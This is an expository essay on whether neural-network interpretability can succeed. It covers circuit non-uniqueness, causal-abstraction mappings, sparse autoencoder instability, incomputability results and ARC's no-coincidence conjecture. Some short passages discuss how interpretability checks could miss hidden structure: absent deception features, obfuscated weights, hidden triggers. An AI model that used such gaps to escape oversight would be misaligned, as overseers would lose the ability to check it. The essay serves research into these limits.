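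### Four ways for explanations to differ

| How the explanations differ | Example | Do they predict different results? |
|---|---|---|
| They describe one mechanism in different words | a gate read as "not both" or as "at least one is 0" | no |
| They give different amounts of detail | a list of neurons and a logic circuit | no, where both apply |
| They describe separate routes in the network | nodes A and B in the toy network | no, unless each claims to be the only route |
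| They are rivals | the two XOR formulas, as accounts of the same two units | yes |

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example of explanations that differ in their amount of detail. They built a network of 13 neurons that takes four numbers and checks whether "the first two are equal" has the same answer as "the last two are equal". One neuron computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The two neurons have equal values exactly when the two numbers are equal, so a higher-level description can replace the pair with a single yes-or-no value.

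To check that such a description is right, one can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both must give the same answer:

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. If this holds for every intervention in question, the algorithm leaves out detail but makes no false predictions, so it is compatible with the list of neurons.

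Language models often have separate routes to the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "Hydra effect", in which some attention heads contribute more after an investigator removes others. It also cites Dutta and colleagues, who found several parallel paths in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer at once. If a network has one route through A and another through B, it is true to say that either route exists, but a complete explanation includes both. The claim that the only route is through A implies that deleting A destroys the behaviour, so a single deletion can refute it.

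The criteria leave a question about the network undecided only when rival explanations predict different outputs for some input or intervention that the specification leaves out. A further experiment may settle the question, as fixing a gate at 0 or 1 does for the XOR formulas, if the investigator can carry it out and knows which internal values to change.

Two explanations might also make the same predictions for every possible input and every possible intervention. No measurement of the network could then support or refute the claim that only one of them is true, so an investigator can treat them as two descriptions of the same mechanism.

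### 75 circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't tell from a list of edges which kind of difference separates two circuits, so they have to test for it. Makou and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In their task, a language model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are.

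They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the model's training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three independent samples from each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for two from different bands. The difference is small, but it was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

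To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared. They then added the edges that ACDC had found for one condition only, and measured how much these improved accuracy on that condition and on the others:

| Model | Accuracy of the edges shared by all five, relative to the full circuit | Gain on the edges' own condition | Gain on the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
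| 70M | 71% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 67% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 53% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 45% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 14% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much with other words as with their own. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points.

The models do not need these edges either. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the performance gap between the edges shared by all five and the complete circuit. This larger set matters because the edges shared by all five perform poorly by themselves in the largest model.

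The edges common to all conditions also provide evidence about which algorithm the circuits share. They include many attention heads of two known types. Some attend to the preceding word. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current sequence and copy what came next. In the 1B model, every head that met the criteria for an induction head belonged to the shared core.

Much of the variation seems to come from the search. Even within one band, only 21 to 27 per cent of the largest model's edges appeared in all three extractions. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample was about as accurate on another sample as on its own. If either of two edges is sufficient, ACDC has to keep one of them, and a slight change in wording can determine which.

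The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, the circuits for rarer words were right 92.1 per cent of the time on more common words, but the circuits for more common words were right only 71.7 per cent of the time on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits contain more edges, including most of those in the common-word circuits. A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, supports their account. The rare-word circuits for that task were not systematically larger, and the imbalance was reversed in four of the five models.

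They also copied internal values from a run on words from one band into a run on words from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied values at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the copying worked best in late layers, where it may have just carried over an answer the model had already computed.

The experiments don't show whether each model has one route that ACDC represents in different ways or several routes that can each perform the task. Finding out would require removing several circuits together, in different combinations. Either way, the 75 circuits don't support rival accounts of how the models treat rare words.

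### Would the tests detect two different mechanisms?

A test that always found circuits to be interchangeable would be useless. Makou and colleagues therefore trained each of ten small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which to use. Under the first rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

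Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, direct deletions confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on multi-layer perceptrons. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and tests on these six:

| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in common | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's inputs | 99.9% | 57.7% |

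The scoring compared the right answer with the answer the other rule would give, so 57.7 per cent is not much better than guessing. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as cleanly separated as those in the small transformers. Mechanisms in an ordinary language model may share parts, and the control does not show that the tests could tell such mechanisms apart. The circuits also treat each edge as a whole, so they could miss differences between word positions or between features within a component.

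### Circuits that every task uses

Circuits might also work across conditions because they contain parts necessary for everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for such parts in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, logic, identifying names and answering science questions.

They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the units that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then asked whether the circuits were consistent, meaning that the same units recur from one example to the next, and specific, meaning that removing a task's own circuit does more harm to it than removing another task's. The answers depended on the units, as these results for circuits found with EAP-IG show:

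| | Attention heads and whole perceptrons | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurred in at least half of the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them multi-layer perceptrons, appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Circuits of neurons were task-specific but inconsistent. In a further test on one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

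The two descriptions are at different levels, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that shared components are poor evidence of a shared algorithm. Addition and science questions use most of the same large components, presumably because both need general processing. The Pythia experiments show that a difference in edges is also poor evidence that the algorithms differ.

This somewhat weakens the case for a single copying mechanism, since general-purpose parts could account for some of the transfer between conditions. The objection is weaker for circuits made of edges. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the shared core, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points, depending on the model. In their main tests, they kept only the chosen edges, which excludes much of this general processing.

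Li and Subramani also found that the search method influenced the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and from a second method, RelP, overlapped by 23 per cent. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. To learn whether the two methods' circuits are competing explanations, one would have to test whether each circuit works where the other does, since low overlap alone doesn't show this. The answer may vary, because *Explanation Multiplicity* reports circuits that are not interchangeable.

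### If any mapping is allowed, any algorithm fits

To test whether a network runs an algorithm, an investigator needs a mapping between the network's values and the algorithm's steps. The designer of a hand-built network knows this mapping, but *Causal Abstraction* notes that looking at a trained network's weights does not reveal it. Researchers therefore often train a mapping as well.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that an unrestricted mapping can always give a perfect fit, covers any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. It assumes that different inputs produce different values in every layer, that every layer can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. (The possible inputs must also be countable, as all finite texts are.)

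Roughly, each input leaves its own pattern in a layer, so a mapping can use the pattern to look up what the algorithm's steps would be for that input. When the investigator changes a step, the mapping can choose a pattern that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm would. The algorithm therefore always seems to fit, but the fit comes from the mapping.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models and sentences with two names, like the one about Laura and Kevin. The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm fitted even models with random weights, which could not do the task, on 100 per cent of interventions. With a linear mapping, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's values, the fit improved during training roughly as the model's performance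 did.

The complicated mappings also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not used in training the mappings. This suggests a way to reject them, since a mapping that has captured something about the model ought to work for new names.

Redefining the variables can make even two small algorithms look alike. Geiger and colleagues describe two circuits that compare four inputs:

| | Circuit P | Circuit Q |
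|---|---|---|
| First intermediate value | 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are equal | 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are equal |
| Second intermediate value | 1 if inputs 3 and 4 are equal | the final answer, computed from all four inputs |
| Output | 1 if the intermediate values are equal | a copy of the second intermediate value |

Changing the first value by hand always changes P's output and never changes Q's. If we know which neurons hold the intermediate values, we can tell the circuits apart with one experiment.

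But P's second value is 1 exactly when Q's two values are equal. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, Q's values are 1 and 0, which differ, so P's second value is 0. This is correct because inputs 3 and 4 differ. A mapping can use this rule to turn Q into P. Under this mapping, setting P's second value to 1 corresponds to making Q's second value a copy of its first, and every intervention on P has a counterpart in Q with the same result. Whether P and Q are rival explanations or two descriptions of one mechanism therefore depends on which mappings the investigator allows.

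Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before researchers could test it on neural networks. Under an early proposal, which Geiger and colleagues trace to Hilary Putnam in 1967, a physical system runs a program if its changes of state can be mapped to the program's. Critics objected that this condition is trivially easy to meet. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose effects on one another match those in the program.

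Restricting the mapping makes the test informative but does not guarantee a unique result. When Méloux and colleagues allowed only whole neurons, essentially the same algorithm could still be mapped onto an XOR network in several ways. The restriction also needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing it case by case, for example using linear mappings if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Geiger and colleagues argue that which mappings to allow is best studied through generalisation and prediction.

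### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights often lead to different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models. This matters because one might expect an autoencoder that discovered the features the model really uses to produce the same list from any starting point.

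How much autoencoders agree across seeds depends on the training method. Those that limit the number of active features through a penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK), even when equally few features were active. Better agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, because a method could produce the same error with every seed.

Agreement also depends on what counts as the same feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the layer and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. But groups of unstable features often covered the same low-dimensional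 part of the layer's values across autoencoders, even if the individual features differed.

This is like describing positions on a map. One person measures how far north and east a place is, and another how far north-east and south-east. They share no directions, but both can describe every place on the map. Likewise, if the model uses the whole plane, neither pair of directions is the true one. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of this, in which the autoencoders recovered the right plane but not the same directions within it.

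Features that differ in this way conflict only if someone claims that the model uses one particular direction in the plane and no other. The disagreement also matters to anyone who treats a list of features as complete. If 70 per cent of the features in one list may be missing from the next, the absence of a deception feature, for example, is poor evidence that the model does not represent deception.

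### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when an incompatible theory fits the evidence equally well. Around 1600, for example, astronomers could choose between Copernicus's system, in which the earth goes round the sun, and Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun goes round the earth and the other planets go round the sun. Both could give the same positions for the planets in the sky. But if the earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and in 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift.

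In other cases, no evidence can ever decide between the explanations. Under Newton's laws, for example, no experiment can show whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Many people conclude that the question has no physical content, and one might say the same about the choice between two explanations of a network that make the same predictions for every input and intervention.

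People who study neural networks can do far more than astronomers to distinguish between rival explanations, because they can rerun the same network exactly and overwrite any value in it. Geiger and colleagues point out that only computation limits this access.

But an experiment on a network relies on assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experiments never test a hypothesis alone, only together with others. Circuit experiments, for example, assume that edges are deleted in the right way. Makou and colleagues usually replaced an edge's value with one from a corrupted prompt, and then the specialised edges helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. When they used 0 instead, this advantage almost disappeared. The second result is inconclusive, because setting edges to 0 left the larger models' circuits with almost no accuracy to compare.

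### Are prediction and control enough?

A pragmatic reply to non-uniqueness is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control a network. Geiger and colleagues adopt the related view that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and saying what would happen if things were different. Paulo and Belrose likewise suggest treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to break down a layer's values rather than a complete list of what the model uses. On the pragmatic view, having two explanations is harmless if both lead to the same answers to every question people will ask.

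This is convincing if people know in advance which questions they will ask. Suppose a bank's network receives an applicant's postcode and ethnic group, and the two always go together in the bank's records. "It rejects people from certain postcodes" and "it rejects people from certain ethnic groups" then predict the same decisions for all past applicants. Someone who only wants to forecast decisions about similar applicants can use either explanation. But a court deciding whether the network discriminates by ethnic group needs to know which one is right, and so does an applicant who has just moved. To find out, one can change the postcode, leave the ethnic group as it is, and run the network again.

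Controlling a network's behaviour can require a fuller explanation than predicting it does. In the toy network, "the output copies X through A" predicts every output correctly, but if someone deletes A to stop the copying, B still copies X. They need an explanation that includes every route. They also need to know what else each part does, since removing one of the large components that Li and Subramani found in every task's circuit could damage unrelated abilities.

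## Can an investigator tell which obstacle is in the way?

Suppose a team spends a year looking for a short explanation of a network and finds none that meets its specification. Perhaps none exists within the size bound, or perhaps one exists and the search missed it. The team may also have found several short explanations and rejected them because they disagreed, in which case the obstacle is non-uniqueness. The team can check its records for rejected explanations, but telling whether the search missed an explanation or none exists is much harder.

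### Why no program can measure the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity would settle the matter if a program could calculate it, but a short argument shows that none can. Suppose a program called LENGTH takes any string of bits and returns its Kolmogorov complexity, and LENGTH itself is 50,000 bits long. A programmer could then use it in a second program:

1. Go through all strings of bits in order, starting with the shortest.
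2. Apply LENGTH to each one.
3. Print the first string whose complexity is above 1,000,000, and stop.

Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of up to 1,000,000 bits. The second program consists of LENGTH plus perhaps 1,000 bits, so it is about 51,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program of 1,000,000 bits or fewer, so LENGTH must be wrong about this string. Making LENGTH longer doesn't help, because the programmer can raise the threshold from a million to a billion by adding about ten bits to the second program.

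Running every shorter program to see what it prints doesn't work either. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. An investigator can run all the candidates side by side and keep the shortest one that has printed the right string so far. This eventually finds the shortest program, but the investigator can't tell when it has. Rao suggests approximating Kolmogorov complexity for practical kinds of model, but such estimates are only upper bounds.

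A limit on running time removes this problem, because every candidate program either stops or runs out of time. The search is then finite but still hopeless for large k, since there are about 2^1,000,001 programs of up to 1,000,000 bits.

### Chaitin's theorem

An investigator might still hope to prove that one particular string has no short program. In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs have a limit. His theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. For every formal system that proves no false statements about complexity, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove

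K(x) > L

for any particular string x.

The proof resembles the argument about LENGTH. A program can go through all proofs in the system until it finds one that ends in "K(x) > 30,000" for some string x, and then print x. If the proof checker takes 20,000 bits and the rest of the program takes 1,000, the program has 21,000 bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that the system had proved to need more than 30,000 bits. Since the system proves nothing false, it cannot contain such a proof.

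By the counting argument for coin flips, almost every million-bit string has a complexity above 999,000. The system in this example could not prove that any of them has a complexity even above 30,000. Adding axioms raises L by at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe them.

The theorem matters less for explanations short enough to read. At about 40 bits per word, 21,000 bits is about 525 words, so the theorem does not rule out proving that a network has no explanation of 100 words (4,000 bits). But the obvious way to prove this would be to eliminate about 2^4,001 programs, including those that never stop.

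### What an observer with limited time can tell

Pseudorandomness creates a similar difficulty for any investigator with limited computing time. Suppose a team has an efficient test that takes a table of outputs and returns either "no short explanation" or "unsure". If the generator is pseudorandom, no efficient test can distinguish coin-flip tables from tables generated from a hidden seed, so this test must return each answer at almost the same rate for both kinds. If it returns "no short explanation" for 99 per cent of coin-flip tables, it must also do so for almost 99 per cent of tables with a hidden seed, and it is wrong about those. If it is never wrong about tables with a hidden seed, it must return "unsure" for almost all coin-flip tables.

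The team can also look at the weights, which helps if the network uses the seed to calculate its outputs. But someone could disguise the calculation. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique from cryptography, rewrites programs without changing what they compute. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that most cryptographers believe this is possible, and that it would defeat analysis of a trained network's weights in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it appears.

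Ordinary training isn't designed to disguise anything, so the worst case may be rare. But the Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses why it might be infeasible to tell some pairs of quite different mechanisms apart. If so, an investigator could face non-uniqueness without being able to demonstrate it.

### What a single example can settle

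The three claims require different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible length | ruling out every candidate within the size bound | one acceptable explanation |
| Non-uniqueness | two incompatible acceptable explanations | showing that no second one exists |
| Search hardness | a proof about a whole family of networks | an efficient method that works for the whole family |

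Finding and checking one short explanation therefore proves that an explanation meeting that specification doesn't have to be long, even if the team found it by luck. But the check has to cover the whole specification. If the specification covers all possible images, an explanation that passes on 500 test images doesn't settle whether any explanation of that size meets it.

An investigator who finds two incompatible explanations of a network has shown that its explanation is not unique and that a short one exists. Finding only one is weak evidence of uniqueness, because the search may have missed another. A single success or failure is also weak evidence of how hard explanations are to find, because that difficulty depends on the worst cases in a family of problems.

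It is easier to prove that no shorter explanation exists when only one form of explanation is allowed. A computer can test all 4,096 subsets of neurons in a 12-neuron network, and Hadad and colleagues proved that some circuits in their digit network were as small as possible. Such a proof can be short. For Simas's digit-reading tree, 15 pairs of inputs are enough to show that no set of 14 blocks reproduces all its predictions. However, these results rule out only explanations of the chosen form. For instance, the clique network's smallest circuit has 8 neurons, but a five-word sentence explains the network's outputs.

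### The no-coincidence conjecture

An investigator can also ask whether there are general grounds to expect an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why, even if they could not prove it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman published in 2025, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Each gate in a reversible circuit can be undone, so the input can always be worked out from the output. The circuits in the conjecture take and return 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

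With n = 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The probability that none does is roughly e^−1,024, or 10^−445. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

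The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V, which receives a circuit and a proposed reason, such that

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some reason whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no reason at all.

An accepted reason does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 10 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 20. Only 1,024 different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so the circuit has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The fact that the first ten bits never change makes property P unsurprising but does not guarantee it. V must accept this fact as a reason, because some circuits of this kind have the property and there may be no further explanation.

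If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows V to make mistakes on rare circuits.

An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. ARC rejected it partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs without checking any explanation. Random sampling doesn't work for P because, when n is large, a sample would almost never contain an input that breaks the property.

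How surprising a result is also depends on how many questions the investigator could have asked. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, gives the example of 1,024 possibilities, each of which takes 10 bits to specify and has a 1 per cent chance of happening. About ten of them should happen without any special reason. Likewise, a team that tries thousands of descriptions of a network should expect some to fit by chance.

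### Is the conjecture likely to be true?

No one appears to have proved or refuted it. ARC suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure behind the property was obvious. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because small circuits have little room for hidden structure.

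*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that the conjecture is stronger than it looks. Under an extra assumption about how circuits translate into one another, V's failure rate on circuits without the property could be reduced from 1 per cent to any smaller fixed level, though this might take much more computing time. The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false. But a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ, and hence P and NP differ, so it would be very hard to find. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes studying the same question in neural networks, which would bring it closer to interpretability.

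For ARC, the surprising fact about a trained network is that it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights. If every such fact has a checkable reason, as ARC conjectures, it is more likely that the team has failed to find the reason. But the reason may be as long as the network, or longer, and ARC does not expect people to understand it. The conjecture therefore gives the team little reason to expect an explanation of a few pages. It also concerns single properties of circuits, and would have to be extended to cover everything a network does.

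### Why the search for reasons may fail

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he doubts that ARC can find such reasons. ARC hopes to train an explanation alongside the network, improving it step by step according to a measure of its quality.

One difficulty is deciding what needs explaining. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training text, and its weights contain no deeper reason. But if investigators may accept any regularity as a brute fact, they could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which is what they want to explain.

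The search may also explain too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which played no part in the model's behaviour.

Matolcsi also questions whether simple reasons always exist. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every side length divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC would have to say that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

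In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher writes that ARC has changed its plan. It now aims to explain every fact about a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about the data. It also wants one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it, so researchers no longer have to decide which behaviours deserve effort. The new goal is clearer than the old one but more ambitious.

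In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats whether an explanation exists and how hard it is to find as separate questions. The director thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC had already named finding explanations as the likely main technical risk.

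The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now tests its ideas on a more concrete task, described in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The task is to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. One version requires only that a suitable explanation exists, while a second requires that a program can find it in about the time training took. ARC reports progress on networks with random weights and on some small trained ones. For structure in general, however, ARC says that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

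### Four tests a team can run

Since nobody can settle the matter in general, a team has to find out how much its own failure means.

The team can test its search method on networks built to contain a known mechanism, for example with Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights. Suppose the team initially thought there was an even chance that its real network had a short explanation. If the method finds 90 per cent of the planted mechanisms, a failure on the real network lowers that chance to 9 per cent. If the method finds only 20 per cent, a failure lowers the chance only to 44 per cent. These figures assume that real mechanisms are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic. The team can also plant larger and larger mechanisms to measure how fast the search time grows.

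A method can return a different circuit from the planted one without having failed. If that circuit meets the specification, the result is evidence of non-uniqueness. Chen and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this kind for assuming that there is only one right answer.

**The team can vary the size bound and the search time.** It first records the smallest error it finds at each size bound. A sudden drop at 40 neurons, for example, suggests a structured explanation that a bound of 30 had excluded. A table of coin flips would produce a slow, steady fall. The search may miss explanations with lower error, so the team should also search ten times as long at a fixed bound. If the error falls, the search was part of the obstacle. If it stays the same, that is weak evidence that nothing better exists, because a table generated from a hidden seed would give the same result.

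An investigator can check whether an explanation is unique by repeating the search with a penalty on overlap with the first result. If the second search finds a good explanation, the investigator can test whether the two conflict or only describe different routes through the network. If it finds none, the first explanation may be unique, or the penalised search may be too weak to find another.

Repeating a search can also uncover a shorter explanation than the first search produced. Chen and colleagues found their three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small only after comparing 20 much larger ones.

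The team can compare the network with one of the same kind, trained on the same images but with labels drawn at random. For 10,000 images and ten possible labels, the random labels contain about 33,000 bits, and almost no set of them has a description much shorter than that. If the size bound is 5,000 bits and the tolerance is strict, the team knows in advance that there is almost certainly no acceptable explanation of how the second network labels those images.

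The planted mechanism is a case where an explanation exists, and the random labels are a case where none does. Together they help interpret the result on the real network:

| Planted mechanism | Random labels | Real network | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | nothing found | explanation found | the network has a short explanation |
| found | nothing found | nothing found | irreducible length, or a mechanism harder to find than the planted one |
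| missed | nothing found | nothing found | the method is too weak to tell |
| found or missed | "explanation" found | explanation found | the specification is too loose |

The last row resembles a result from Sutter and colleagues, who found that with complicated mappings, an algorithm fitted even models with random weights. In that situation, the team should tighten the specification before searching further.

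## Which of the three would make interpretability unsolvable?

None of the three claims would rule out every kind of interpretability, because people want different things from it. Five goals cover most of what they ask for:

- a complete and exact account of a network that a person can read
- a guarantee that holds for all inputs
- a test for one specified property, such as a hidden trigger
- the ability to predict and steer the network's behaviour
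- the one true account of its mechanism.

The table shows what each claim, if true, would mean for each goal. "Irreducible length" here means that no explanation short enough for a person to read is accurate enough. Search hardness is a claim about families of networks, so its column describes the hardest networks in a family.

| Goal | Search hardness | Irreducible length | Non-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
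| Complete, exact and readable account | raises the cost, perhaps too far | rules it out | leaves it untouched |
| Guarantee over all inputs | can put it out of reach | leaves it untouched if a computer may check the proof | leaves it untouched |
| Test for one property | raises the cost, by an amount that depends on the property | leaves it untouched | leaves it untouched unless the rival explanations disagree about the property |
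| Prediction and steering | raises the cost | limits accuracy in unusual cases | raises the cost of steering |
| One true account | raises the cost | leaves it untouched unless the account must be short | rules it out under the criteria in use |

### A complete account that a person can read

An exact account of a network always exists if it can be any length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", which lists every step of the network's calculation for a given input. It proves that the network gives a particular output, but nobody learns much from it. The difficulty comes from requiring the account to be short as well. If the shortest exact account takes a billion bits, no amount of skill or computing power will fit it on a page.

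Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness because of irreducible length. They make an exception for people who can accept worse performance, since they can use a simpler model instead. For example, a bank might replace its network with a 20-leaf decision tree, which would make more mistakes but be short enough to serve as its own complete explanation. For other uses, their theorem does not show that a partial explanation would be enough, because it covers only explanations with no error. They leave open how much shorter an explanation can be if it may be slightly wrong.

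Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also rely mainly on length. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, would have to be at least a billion times shorter. If that were possible, they argue, the model could perhaps be far simpler and more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

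The comparison makes a paragraph-long account seem unlikely but doesn't rule one out, because the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the length of an exact description. A short description wouldn't necessarily make the model efficient, since the program for perfect chess is short but would take impossibly long to run. Hinton's remark assumes that people would have found simple rules if any existed, but the table generated from a secret seed has a simple rule that nobody could find in practice.

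Their argument about unusual cases is stronger. A summary of a model's main features leaves out the many cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks are often in those cases. Someone who tolerates a small average error may get a readable explanation that fails when it matters most, as "the output is always 0" does for the password network.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that carried out one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed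 slightly.

These failures have different causes. The saliency maps met a standard so loose that a partly random network could meet it too, and the account of the BERT neuron was based on too narrow a set of inputs. The Chinchilla result may be due to a long explanation, a hard search or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite side on length. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in the behaviour of such systems. They worry mainly about "alien concepts", which a network uses in its calculations but nobody can translate into human terms. Other concepts may only be unfamiliar, and people could learn those with some effort and a good explanation. If a network depends on alien concepts, even a short explanation of it could be useless to people, so the obstacle would be the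 allowed form of explanation and not its length.

The strong version of the principle allows people as much time, memory aids and other tools as they need, so the limit on an explanation's length is far higher than one paragraph. It also covers only what is important, so it does not imply that the account will be exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could therefore be right that people can understand these systems, even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph will explain them.

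### A guarantee over all inputs

A guarantee is a proof that a statement is true of a network on every possible input. For example, a proof might show that a network that sets drug doses never exceeds a certain limit. A computer can check the proof, so it doesn't matter if the proof is too long for a person to read. It also doesn't matter if there is more than one proof, because any valid proof is enough.

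The difficulty of search is a more serious problem. Confirming the guarantee means showing that no input produces an excessive dose, which is coNP-complete for multi-layer perceptrons with binary inputs.

The proof may also be extremely long. If NP and coNP differ, then under any method of proof, the shortest proofs of some true guarantees of this kind grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. This is a form of irreducible length, but the limit on size is what computers can handle.

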